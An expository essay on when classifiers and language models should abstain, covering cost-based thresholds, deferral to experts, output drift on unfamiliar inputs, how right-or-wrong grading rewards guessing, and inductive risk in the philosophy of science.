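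In an invented case, a driverless car's camera picks up an unclear object ahead, which may be a person or nothing that matters. Driving on when it is a person carries a penalty of 100. Braking hard for nothing carries a penalty of 1, and slowing down to look again carries a penalty of 0.5.

If the car can only brake or continue, it should brake when the probability of a person exceeds 1/101 (about 0.0099). If it can also slow down, it should do so when the probability is between 0.5/100 = 0.005 and 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, and brake above that. This middle range exists because the penalty for slowing down, 0.5, is less than 100/101.

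| Probability of a person | Cost of driving on | Cost of slowing | Cost of braking | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.998 | Drive on |
| 0.7% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.993 | Slow |
| 3% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.97 | Slow |
| 60% | 60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Brake |

The third action takes over cases from both sides. Without it, the car would have driven on at 0.7% and braked at 3%.

Suppose a designer would rather not rank the two errors and gives each a cost of 1. The two-action threshold moves to 0.5, the same threshold that Elkan finds implicit in learning methods built to maximise accuracy. The middle region, where the car slows, disappears because the cost of slowing, 0.5, is no longer below the limit of 1/2. The car therefore drives on towards an object that has a 40% chance of being a person.

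The designer could instead give both errors a cost of 100 and leave the cost of slowing at 0.5. The thresholds would then be 0.005 and 0.995, and the car would slow for almost every unclear object. Whatever their size, equal costs imply that a needless stop is as bad as hitting a person. That is also a preference, and few people would defend it openly.

The middle region is also where two classifiers disagree, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) proves for equal error costs. One classifier outputs "positive" only above $1-d$, the other does so above $d$, and the system abstains wherever their outputs differ. An engineer can therefore build an abstaining system from two ordinary classifiers trained with different error costs.

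### Setting a target instead of a cost

Organisations often find it easier to state a target than a cost. A manager might require the system to answer at least 60% of cases, or allow at most 5% of its answers to be wrong. In 1957, Chow mentioned the target of minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. *MOBA* (2019) explains that a limit on abstention is attractive because it requires knowing only the costs of errors, whereas the cost-based approach also requires the cost of rejection.

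Franc and colleagues compared three goals: minimise total cost, minimise error at a fixed coverage, and maximise coverage at a fixed error rate among the answers given. They proved that the best strategy has the same form for all three. The system computes the expected loss of answering each input, then answers if the loss is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. If many inputs lie exactly on the threshold, the system may have to choose at random which of them to answer.

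The instructions lead to different results when conditions change. Suppose a machine reads 100 forms a day and misreads 2% of easy forms and 20% of hard ones. On an ordinary day, 60 forms are easy and 40 are hard, but when the scanner's glass is dirty, only 30 are easy.

| Instruction | Ordinary day: answered | Wrong answers | Dirty glass: answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining costs a tenth of an error | 60 | 2% | 30 | 2% |
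| Answer at least 60% of forms | 60 | 2% | 60 | 11% |
| At most 5% of answers wrong | 72 | 5% | 36 | 5% |

The dirty glass harms people whose forms the machine misreads if the coverage is fixed, but if the error rate is fixed, the clerks have 36 more forms to read and more people have to wait.

The last row also contains a hidden price. To reach an average of 5%, the machine answers 12 of the 40 hard forms on an ordinary day, picked at random, and each of those answers has a 20% chance of being wrong. Under Chow's rule that is what a machine would do only if abstaining cost 0.2. A manager who asks for 5% has thus set $d$ at 0.2, probably without knowing it. (*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for recovering equivalent costs from thresholds.)

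Still, a fixed coverage sometimes describes the problem more accurately than a cost per referral. If a clinic's only specialist can read 20 scans a day, the clinic has a real limit on referrals, and a made-up cost would obscure it.

A system can meet a limit on total error and still fail badly on a rare category. If one object in a hundred is a person, a car that misses every person but gets everything else right is wrong only 1% of the time. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each category. Its method learns two overlapping regions, which must contain, for example, at least 95% of the true members of category 0 and at least 95% of the true members of category 1, respectively. The system abstains where the regions overlap, and training makes that overlap as small as possible.

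The method was tested on several datasets, with both error limits set at 5%. One dataset held six measurements of the spine and pelvis for 310 patients, of whom 210 had a disorder. The best version abstained on 26% of the test patients, compared with 35% for a method from 2014, and its error rates were 4.7% for healthy patients and 5.4% for the others. On simulated telescope data it abstained on 43% of events, compared with 60% for the older method. On one volunteer's brain recordings, where the task was to distinguish imagined left-hand movements from right-hand ones, several versions abstained less than 1% of the time. Because the same limits led to such different rates of abstention, anyone who sets them before seeing the data can't know how often the method will abstain.

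The limits are also not quite guarantees. Kalan and colleagues proved that a method without randomness may have to exceed them slightly to avoid abstaining far more than necessary. The spine results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the abstention rate, because each test set had only 93 patients.

### Risk–coverage curves

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk–coverage trade-off. They studied it mainly in a setting without noise, where a perfect classifier exists among the candidates and the system can aim for zero errors on the inputs it accepts. In most real tasks some errors remain. To see how many, engineers move the threshold from lenient to strict and plot a curve of the share of inputs answered against the error rate among those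 answers.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. With a lenient confidence threshold, the system answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. With a stricter threshold, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong.

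The stricter setting withheld about 105 answers, roughly half of them right, and avoided about 52 errors. Whether this lowers the total cost depends on $d$, since abstaining must cost less than about half as much as an error. The curve shows which combinations are available but doesn't include these costs, so it can't be used alone to choose between the settings. With a perfect ranking of the answers, the system could have answered about 75% of the questions without error, so much of what it lost was due to imperfect confidence scores.

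Researchers often rank methods by the area under the curve. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected error rate if someone picked the target coverage at random, with every value equally likely. A clinic that must answer 90% of its cases gains nothing from a method's advantage at 30% coverage.

### Deferring to a particular person

Chow's $d$ is the same for every input. But if abstaining means handing the case to someone else, the cost depends on who that is and how well they handle such cases, which learning to defer takes into account. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, considers a system that can pass each input to one of several experts, who may be people or larger models. Each expert has a cost that can vary with the input and the correct answer. Ordinary abstention is the special case of one expert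 with a constant cost.

If an error costs 1, the cost of sending input $x$ to expert $j$ might be

$$c_j(x) = \text{fee}_j + P(\text{expert } j \text{ is wrong about } x)$$

and the system should defer to the cheapest expert if that cost is below $1 - p_{\max}$. Say a model is 85% sure of its reading of a scan, so answering has an expected cost of 0.15. A junior doctor has a fee of 0.05 and misreads 12% of similar scans, which makes 0.17. A specialist has a fee of 0.10 and misreads 2%, which makes 0.12. The specialist should get the scan. If the patient is a child and this specialist treats only adults, the error rate might be 15% and the cost 0.25, in which case the model should answer itself although it is no surer than before.

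Engineers can train the model and the deferral function together. Mao also studies a two-stage method that adds deferral to a finished model, which suits organisations that already have one. Both methods need records of how each expert did on many kinds of input. Unfamiliar cases are the most important ones to hand over, but if an expert has no record on them, the expected loss from deferring to that expert is hard to estimate.

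A related mistake can arise when assigning costs. Elkan discusses a well-known set of German loan data whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to somebody who defaults, 1 to refusing somebody who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing leaves the bank with the same money whatever the applicant would have done, so Elkan argues that both refusals must have the same cost. With only two actions, lending and refusing, the mistake happens not to change any decision, because the bank should refuse above a default probability of 1/6 whether or not the costs are corrected.

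How costs are counted matters once a lending system can refer applicants to a loan officer as well as approve or refuse them. If the system assigns a cost of 0 to every refusal and 0.2 to every review, refusal always has the lower cost and the system never refers anyone. Review is worthwhile only because the officer will approve some good customers, so the calculation has to include that gain. Any constant cost for abstention includes an assumption about what the next person will do.

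### When the probabilities are wrong

All these thresholds depend on calibrated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories as a partial remedy.

Some errors are easy to correct. If a model learned from data in which a share $b$ of cases were positive, but the true share in use is $b'$, Elkan's correction can be written in terms of odds:

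$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'}{1-b'}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}$$

Suppose engineers trained the car's model on pictures, half of which showed people, but only 1% of unclear objects on real roads are people. When the model reports a 30% probability that an object is a person, the corrected probability is about 0.4%. That is below the 0.5% threshold, so the car should drive on. Without the correction, it would slow down. Other models report probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. For these, Elkan recommends finding a workable threshold by experiment.

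Thresholds close to zero are hard to check even with familiar inputs. If 1,000 objects each have a 0.5% chance of being a person, the expected number of people is five, but chance could easily produce two or nine. The car's decision to slow down depends on that 0.5%, and an engineer needs many thousands of examples to tell whether it is accurate.

Chow's rule deals only with ambiguous inputs, as Hu notes, so it may offer no correction for novel ones. If a model gives a 95% probability that the courier's face belongs to some employee, the expected cost of answering looks like 0.05. The cost table also covers only people and, separately, things that do not matter, so it assigns no cost to hitting a deer or a fallen motorcycle.

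Smaller changes also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Ortiz cut the number of video frames given to the model from up to 18 to 6. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, so Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect missing evidence. The practical damage was milder than this suggests, because at the same threshold the error rate stayed near 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

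Changes over time can do more harm. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising a confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of scores is more accurate, on average, than all the scores above it. In tests on film ratings, Doku used the number of past ratings to measure confidence. This measure worked when the system was unsure because it had few ratings. When the data were split by date, so that tastes could change in between, accuracy fell at some steps as the threshold rose, as often as it did with random abstention. Other measures, such as disagreement among several models, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

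### When the price of abstaining is not constant

In the road example, slowing down costs 0.5 whether or not anybody is there. If the cost of hitting a person rises from 100 to 1,000, the lower threshold falls to 0.0005, but slowing still has a lower expected cost than braking until the probability that someone is there reaches 0.5. The value placed on a life doesn't affect the choice between slowing and braking, because the calculation includes no risk that a slowing car will hit someone.

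In Hu's general rule, the cost of abstaining can depend on what the input really is. Suppose a slowing car still hits 2% of the people it should have braked for. If hitting a person costs 100, slowing costs 0.5 when nobody is there and 2.5 when somebody is. The upper threshold, above which the car should brake, then drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. If hitting a person costs 1,000, it drops to about 0.02. A small flaw in the fallback action therefore changes the right decision from slowing to braking for most cases in the middle region.

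The harm of being turned away also differs between people. At an office door, an employee with a phone and a colleague upstairs loses a few minutes, but a courier on a deadline may lose a day's pay, so an average of the two losses would not accurately describe either person's.

The cost of abstaining also depends on the reviewer's workload. Suppose one reviewer can handle ten cases an hour. In the standard model of a single queue, in which both arrivals and handling times are random, a case takes $1/(10-\lambda)$ hours on average from arrival to decision, where $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per hour. At five an hour that is 12 minutes, at nine it is an hour, and at nine and a half it is two hours. A more cautious threshold sends more cases to the reviewer, which raises the cost of every abstention, including those that were worthwhile before. The designer therefore has to work out the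 threshold and the cost of abstaining together, and do so again when reviewing capacity changes.

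## What does a trained model do if nobody has chosen a fallback?

Chow's rule can set a threshold only after somebody has decided how bad an error is compared with abstaining. If nobody has, the system still outputs something for an unfamiliar input. Training lowers the average loss on familiar examples, but the choice of loss and the mix of examples also affect the output for quite different inputs.

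### The best answer without looking

Suppose a contestant has to guess the age of everyone in a photograph collection without seeing the photographs. If the penalty is the square of each error, the best plan is to give the collection's average age every time. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this kind of answer the optimal constant solution. It is the single output with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

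$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the loss. The photographs do not appear in the formula.

The constant depends on the loss. With squared error, it is the average of the correct answers. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct category falls. The constant is then each category's share of the training data, which is 10% each for CIFAR-10, with its ten equally common categories. For models that output an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, the constant is the average with a wide margin.

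Kang and colleagues found that a network's outputs tend to move towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. Many researchers had expected networks to behave erratically on such inputs and often be confidently wrong.

They used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The CIFAR-10 network was tested on damaged pictures, and the ImageNet network on sketches and artistic renditions of objects it had learned from photographs. A network trained on product pictures of furniture was tested on clip art. Others were tested on blurred faces, skin lesions from patients in other countries, new subtypes of known animals and objects (two datasets), and reviews by different Amazon customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data, which gave a score between 0.5 (indistinguishable) and 1 (always distinguishable).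 The network's outputs were generally closer to the constant when this score was higher. The trend held for three loss functions and for image and text networks.

Every input in the classification tests belonged to a category on the list, so the experiments covered cases like the dog in a raincoat but not cases like the fox. The Amazon result is also weaker than it looks, because the test set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

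Predictions can also stop drifting far short of the constant, which for a digit classifier is about 10% per digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier still averaged 91% confidence on random noise. Kang and colleagues cite that work as support for their view, since the classifier was less confident on noise than on real digits. Both readings are fair, but an operator who needs the system to stop when it receives noise will care more about the 91%.

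### Why the outputs drift

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of features $\phi$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of constants $b$ called biases, and applies a simple function $\sigma$, such as replacing negative numbers with zero:

$$\phi_{\text{next}} = \sigma(W\phi + b)$$

Only $W\phi$ depends on the input. The features of training inputs lie mostly along a few directions, and training makes the weights respond mainly to those directions. An unfamiliar input's features point partly in other directions, so multiplying by the weights shrinks them. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

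Suppose the last layer of a network that estimates ages computes $20u + 0v + 33$, where $u$ and $v$ are two features and 33 is the average age in the training data. A familiar face with $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ gets an estimate of 53. An unfamiliar picture may have a feature vector of almost the same length but in a different direction, such as $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.99$. Its estimate is 35, close to the average, because the weight on $v$ is zero.

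Kang and colleagues checked these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the pictures, $W\phi$ shrank in the later layers, and less of each feature list lay in the directions that the weights respond to. They also calculated the networks' output with the features near the end all set to zero, leaving only the biases, and found it was close to the optimal constant. A larger ImageNet network showed the same trends.

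They also proved, for a simplified type of deep network, that features have little effect on the output unless they lie close to one direction in each layer. The theory supports less firmly the other half of the explanation, that the final bias approximates the optimal constant. In the simplified network, this bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between categories. It approximates the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of categories as the whole training set, but they may not.

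### Inputs that move the other way

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. One involved adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to mislead a model. When they altered handwritten digits with a standard attack, the outputs were further from the constant than for ordinary digits, and the features grew instead of shrinking. The attack probably pushes the features towards the directions that the weights respond to. Any caution that comes from the drift therefore gives little protection against someone trying to defeat the system.

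The other exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimated ages from faces. Its estimates followed the pattern when the pictures were blurred, but with impulse noise, which scatters random specks over the picture, they rose and moved away from the constant. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An operator could hardly have predicted that blur and specks would have opposite effects, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet specify when the drift will occur.

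Later work has narrowed the claim to certain kinds of network. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) reports that standard networks "explode" on simple test problems, with outputs that keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. Using a theory of very wide networks, it proves that this can be prevented by a single layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread. This supports only part of the earlier result, because a bounded output need not be the optimal constant. Normalisation also cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with and without it.

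*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts that the drift to a constant is a counterexample to its own argument that networks diverge on unfamiliar inputs. It limits that argument to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation. It also suggests that drifting to a constant is in one respect more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible value. If an age estimator returned 400, somebody would check the camera, but an estimate of 35 would probably be recorded without question.

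### Ten classes and a penalty of four

Kang and colleagues also showed how to turn the drift into a useful fallback. In their CIFAR-10 example, a system earns +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network learns to predict the reward for each of these eleven actions, and the system takes the action with the highest prediction. Without the picture, naming any particular class would be right one time in ten, so its average reward is

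$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

Abstaining always earns 0. As a picture becomes less familiar, the predictions drift towards −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains.

A standard classifier trained on the same pictures has no output for abstaining. Even when its probabilities have drifted to nearly 10% each, it returns whichever class is slightly more probable.

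On four datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards for familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting system abstained more often and did increasingly better than the classifier, which almost never abstained. It also came fairly close to an ideal system whose threshold had been tuned on the unfamiliar images.

The comparison is a little unfair to classifiers. Under these rewards, answering has a positive expected reward only when the probability of being right exceeds 80%, so an engineer could add that threshold to the standard classifier. It would then abstain too once its probabilities had drifted towards 10%. The reward-predicting system's advantage is that somebody had already included the −4 and the 0 in its training.

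With other rewards and penalties, the same drift would have led to guessing. If there are $K$ equally common classes, a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of $c$ for a wrong one, blind guessing beats abstaining whenever $c < 1/(K-1)$, which for ten classes means any penalty below 1/9.

Unequal category sizes can have a much larger effect. Suppose that 95% of the objects in a driverless car's training data are not people, and that its designers use the same rewards. The average reward for answering "not a person" is $0.95 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.75$, which is better than abstaining. If the drift occurs, the car will classify unfamiliar objects as "not a person". Abstaining would be the best blind answer only if the penalty for missing a person exceeded 19. A team that happened to collect many more pictures of traffic cones than of pedestrians would have set this fallback without discussing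 it.

### How language models acquire a blind guess

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples how to respond to users. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked where the model's answers to unfamiliar questions come from. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible but false statement.)

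Some fine-tuning examples concern things the model did not learn in pretraining. It can't work out those answers from what it learned, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. One hypothesis is that the model then gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar training questions, and evenly across A to D for familiar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers approached 50% B and 50% C. In a trivia experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels but didn't match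 them to unfamiliar questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity.

They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. In one version abstaining also cost 3, and in the other it cost nothing. A random guess among four options has an expected score of

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

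That is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the first version of the model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained, as expected from the arithmetic.

The image networks' outputs drifted towards an average over all their training data, whereas the language model's drifted towards the answers attached to the unfamiliar part of its fine-tuning data. Whoever writes those answers is choosing a fallback, perhaps without realising it, since they usually cannot tell which questions will be unfamiliar to the model. A writer who looks up an obscure date and enters it correctly may be teaching the model to supply a date whenever someone asks for one.

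### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages of training encourage guessing. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

The account of pretraining in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies even if the training text contains no errors. To produce only true statements, a model would have to tell true statements from false ones. The paper proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting an even mix of true and false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the text indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% appear only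 once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, assuming it is calibrated, as pretraining tends to make it.

Later training could correct this, but developers judge the results with tests that usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, for an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a reasonable answer containing invented facts.

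Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 means 3, and a target of 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) The −4 in the image example corresponds to a target of 0.8, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the terms of Chow's rule, the cost of abstaining is $1 - t$, or 0.2.

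Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the real harm it does, but that this harm varies too much between applications and users for that to be practical. They therefore accept somewhat arbitrary, or even random, targets, provided the instructions state them. This would test whether a model can adjust to a given target, but somebody still has to choose the target when the model goes into use.

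### Questions without an answer

The argument about grading shows that guessing is rewarded, but not how much grading has changed models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training, while others depend on personal opinion or leave out a necessary fact. In one, the model must work out how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. Many of the questions are of a familiar kind, so the benchmark mainly tests how models handle missing information and ambiguity rather than novelty.

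The main measure is how often a model abstains on such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a definite answer, including one that expresses doubt or answers only part of the question. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Across 20 models, results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models in the Llama family did no better than smaller ones. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

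The comparison between training methods is likely to stay relevant for longer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the same models without it. They often invented the missing facts, and they gave definite answers even when their written reasoning included doubts. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, reduced abstention. That stage grades answers as right or wrong during training, so Kalai and colleagues would predict this effect.

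*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models hold internal information about whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it cannot. Better detection alone would not fix this, because the models already have the information and training has not connected it to a fallback action. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention, though they doubt that it improves the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

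### How often newer models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four newer models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They published each model's accuracy and its score with 1 point deducted for every wrong answer. The difference between those two numbers is the share of wrong answers, and the remaining questions are abstentions. A useful measure of guessing is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it did not answer correctly.

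| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The most accurate model also had the highest guessing rate, so a user who looked only at accuracy would not notice this. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, partly because it left a third of the questions unanswered. Rounding in the published scores could shift the last column by a few points, and newer models have replaced all four models.

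Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. With a stated penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, without any retraining. Some of the earlier guessing therefore occurred because the instructions did not include a penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, and each would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

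### What more abstention costs

Abstaining more often also withholds right answers. In the same study, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. With the ordinary questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right ones from 71% to 61%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 thus lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones, while Gemini lost 10 and avoided 19. Both results are improvements if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would give both systems lower scores.

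*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning with confidence targets can improve abstention in Qwen3-14B, an open model. Four variants, with three runs each, produced no consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so a large laboratory might get a different result.

Another approach worked better. It left the original model unchanged and used a separate selector, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers marked right or wrong, to decide which answers to release. On questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's own estimate that an answer was true, released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the selector released about 264 right answers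 and the filter 156, with roughly 45 wrong ones in both cases. The selector still withheld answers to 691 questions, all of which have a known answer.

The gain only partly carried over to a second collection, NQ-Open, where the selector beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstained. Its released answers must therefore have been right less often than required by one or both of the confidence targets in the test. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA. A learned fallback is itself a trained model, so it can also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

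A model can also abandon an answer partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small extra network to estimate, at each step of a written solution, the probability that the final answer will be right. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the system stops when the estimate falls below the reward set for abstaining. That reward plays the same role as the confidence target $t$.

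On difficult mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5 got 43% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 91% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. Out of 1,000 problems, right answers fell from 430 to 91 and wrong ones from 570 to 9. The system withheld 339 right answers to avoid 561 wrong ones, so abstaining this often is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Phi-3, a weaker model that started at 16% and so had fewer right answers to lose, the figure is about 0.12.

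### A labelled guess instead of silence

A person who asks a hard question may prefer "probably 1842, but I'm not sure" to "I don't know". Someone searching an archive, for example, can check 1842 first and lose only a few minutes if it is wrong. Strict grading has no separate category for such a reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that right, wrong and abstain are deliberately simple categories, and that it would be desirable to score phrases such as "I would guess". AbstentionBench counts an answer that clearly expresses doubt as an abstention, so a model could do well on it without ever refusing to help.

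There is a good theoretical case for labelling answers with the model's confidence. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. A user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good has a confidence target of 50% and should want the answer. If a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm, the target is 90% and the user should not rely on it. Any fixed threshold will fail one of these users, whereas an answer marked "60%" lets each decide. Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a confidence target, which makes it harder for a system to decide for them.

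The main weakness of confidence labels is that they can be inaccurate. The four models that scored below zero at a penalty of 9 had been told to answer only when they were more than 90% confident, but fewer than 90% of their answers were right. Labelling those answers "at least 90% sure" would have misled users. Ortiz's video model had a similar fault, since its median stated confidence did not fall when it received fewer frames. Inaccurate labels may be worse than none if they persuade people to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

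These experiments score answers, so they do not measure how many users prefer a labelled guess or whether people act sensibly on the label. To find out, researchers would have to give people both kinds of reply and measure what they do next, including how often they act on a wrong guess. The result would probably depend on the task, because a wrong date in a family history does less harm than a wrong dose for a dog.

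A label also helps only if it reaches someone who can use it. When a language model fills in a database field or passes its answer to another program, the format may have room for an answer such as "1842" but not for a label such as "probably".

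## Is choosing a fallback a value judgement?

A value judgement is about what is good or bad, or what matters more, and measurement alone cannot settle it. Thresholds and fallback actions can look purely technical. Since the late 1940s, philosophers of science have argued over the closely related question of whether a scientist can call evidence strong enough without judging how bad a mistake would be.

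### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements in their role as scientists. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. To accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. In Rudner's example, we would demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

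Suppose that scrapping a good batch of either product counts as a loss of 1, selling bad buckles as a loss of 10 and selling a toxic drug as a loss of 100,000. By the usual threshold formula, the manufacturer should sell the buckles if they are at least 91% likely to be good, but the drug only if it is at least 99.999% likely to be safe. If a test gave both batches a 95% chance of being good, the manufacturer should therefore sell the buckles and scrap the drug.

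Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the first atomic bomb, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question in those terms.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". He also argued that values have no bearing on whether evidence supports a hypothesis. The harm of poisoning, for example, does not make a drug more likely to be poisonous. Likewise, the harm of missing a tumour is a good reason to lower a classifier's threshold for an alarm, but not to report a higher probability of a tumour.

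### Borderline slides

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that inductive risk arises long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. One of her cases concerns dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 but counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify the abnormalities and resorted to majority votes.

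A borderline slide is an ambiguous input, so a pathologist who must label it needs a fallback. Calling every borderline slide harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which favours weaker regulation and puts the public at risk. Calling every one cancerous favours stricter regulation and may impose needless costs on industry. The 1990 count, which the paper industry had requested, led Maine to relax its rules.

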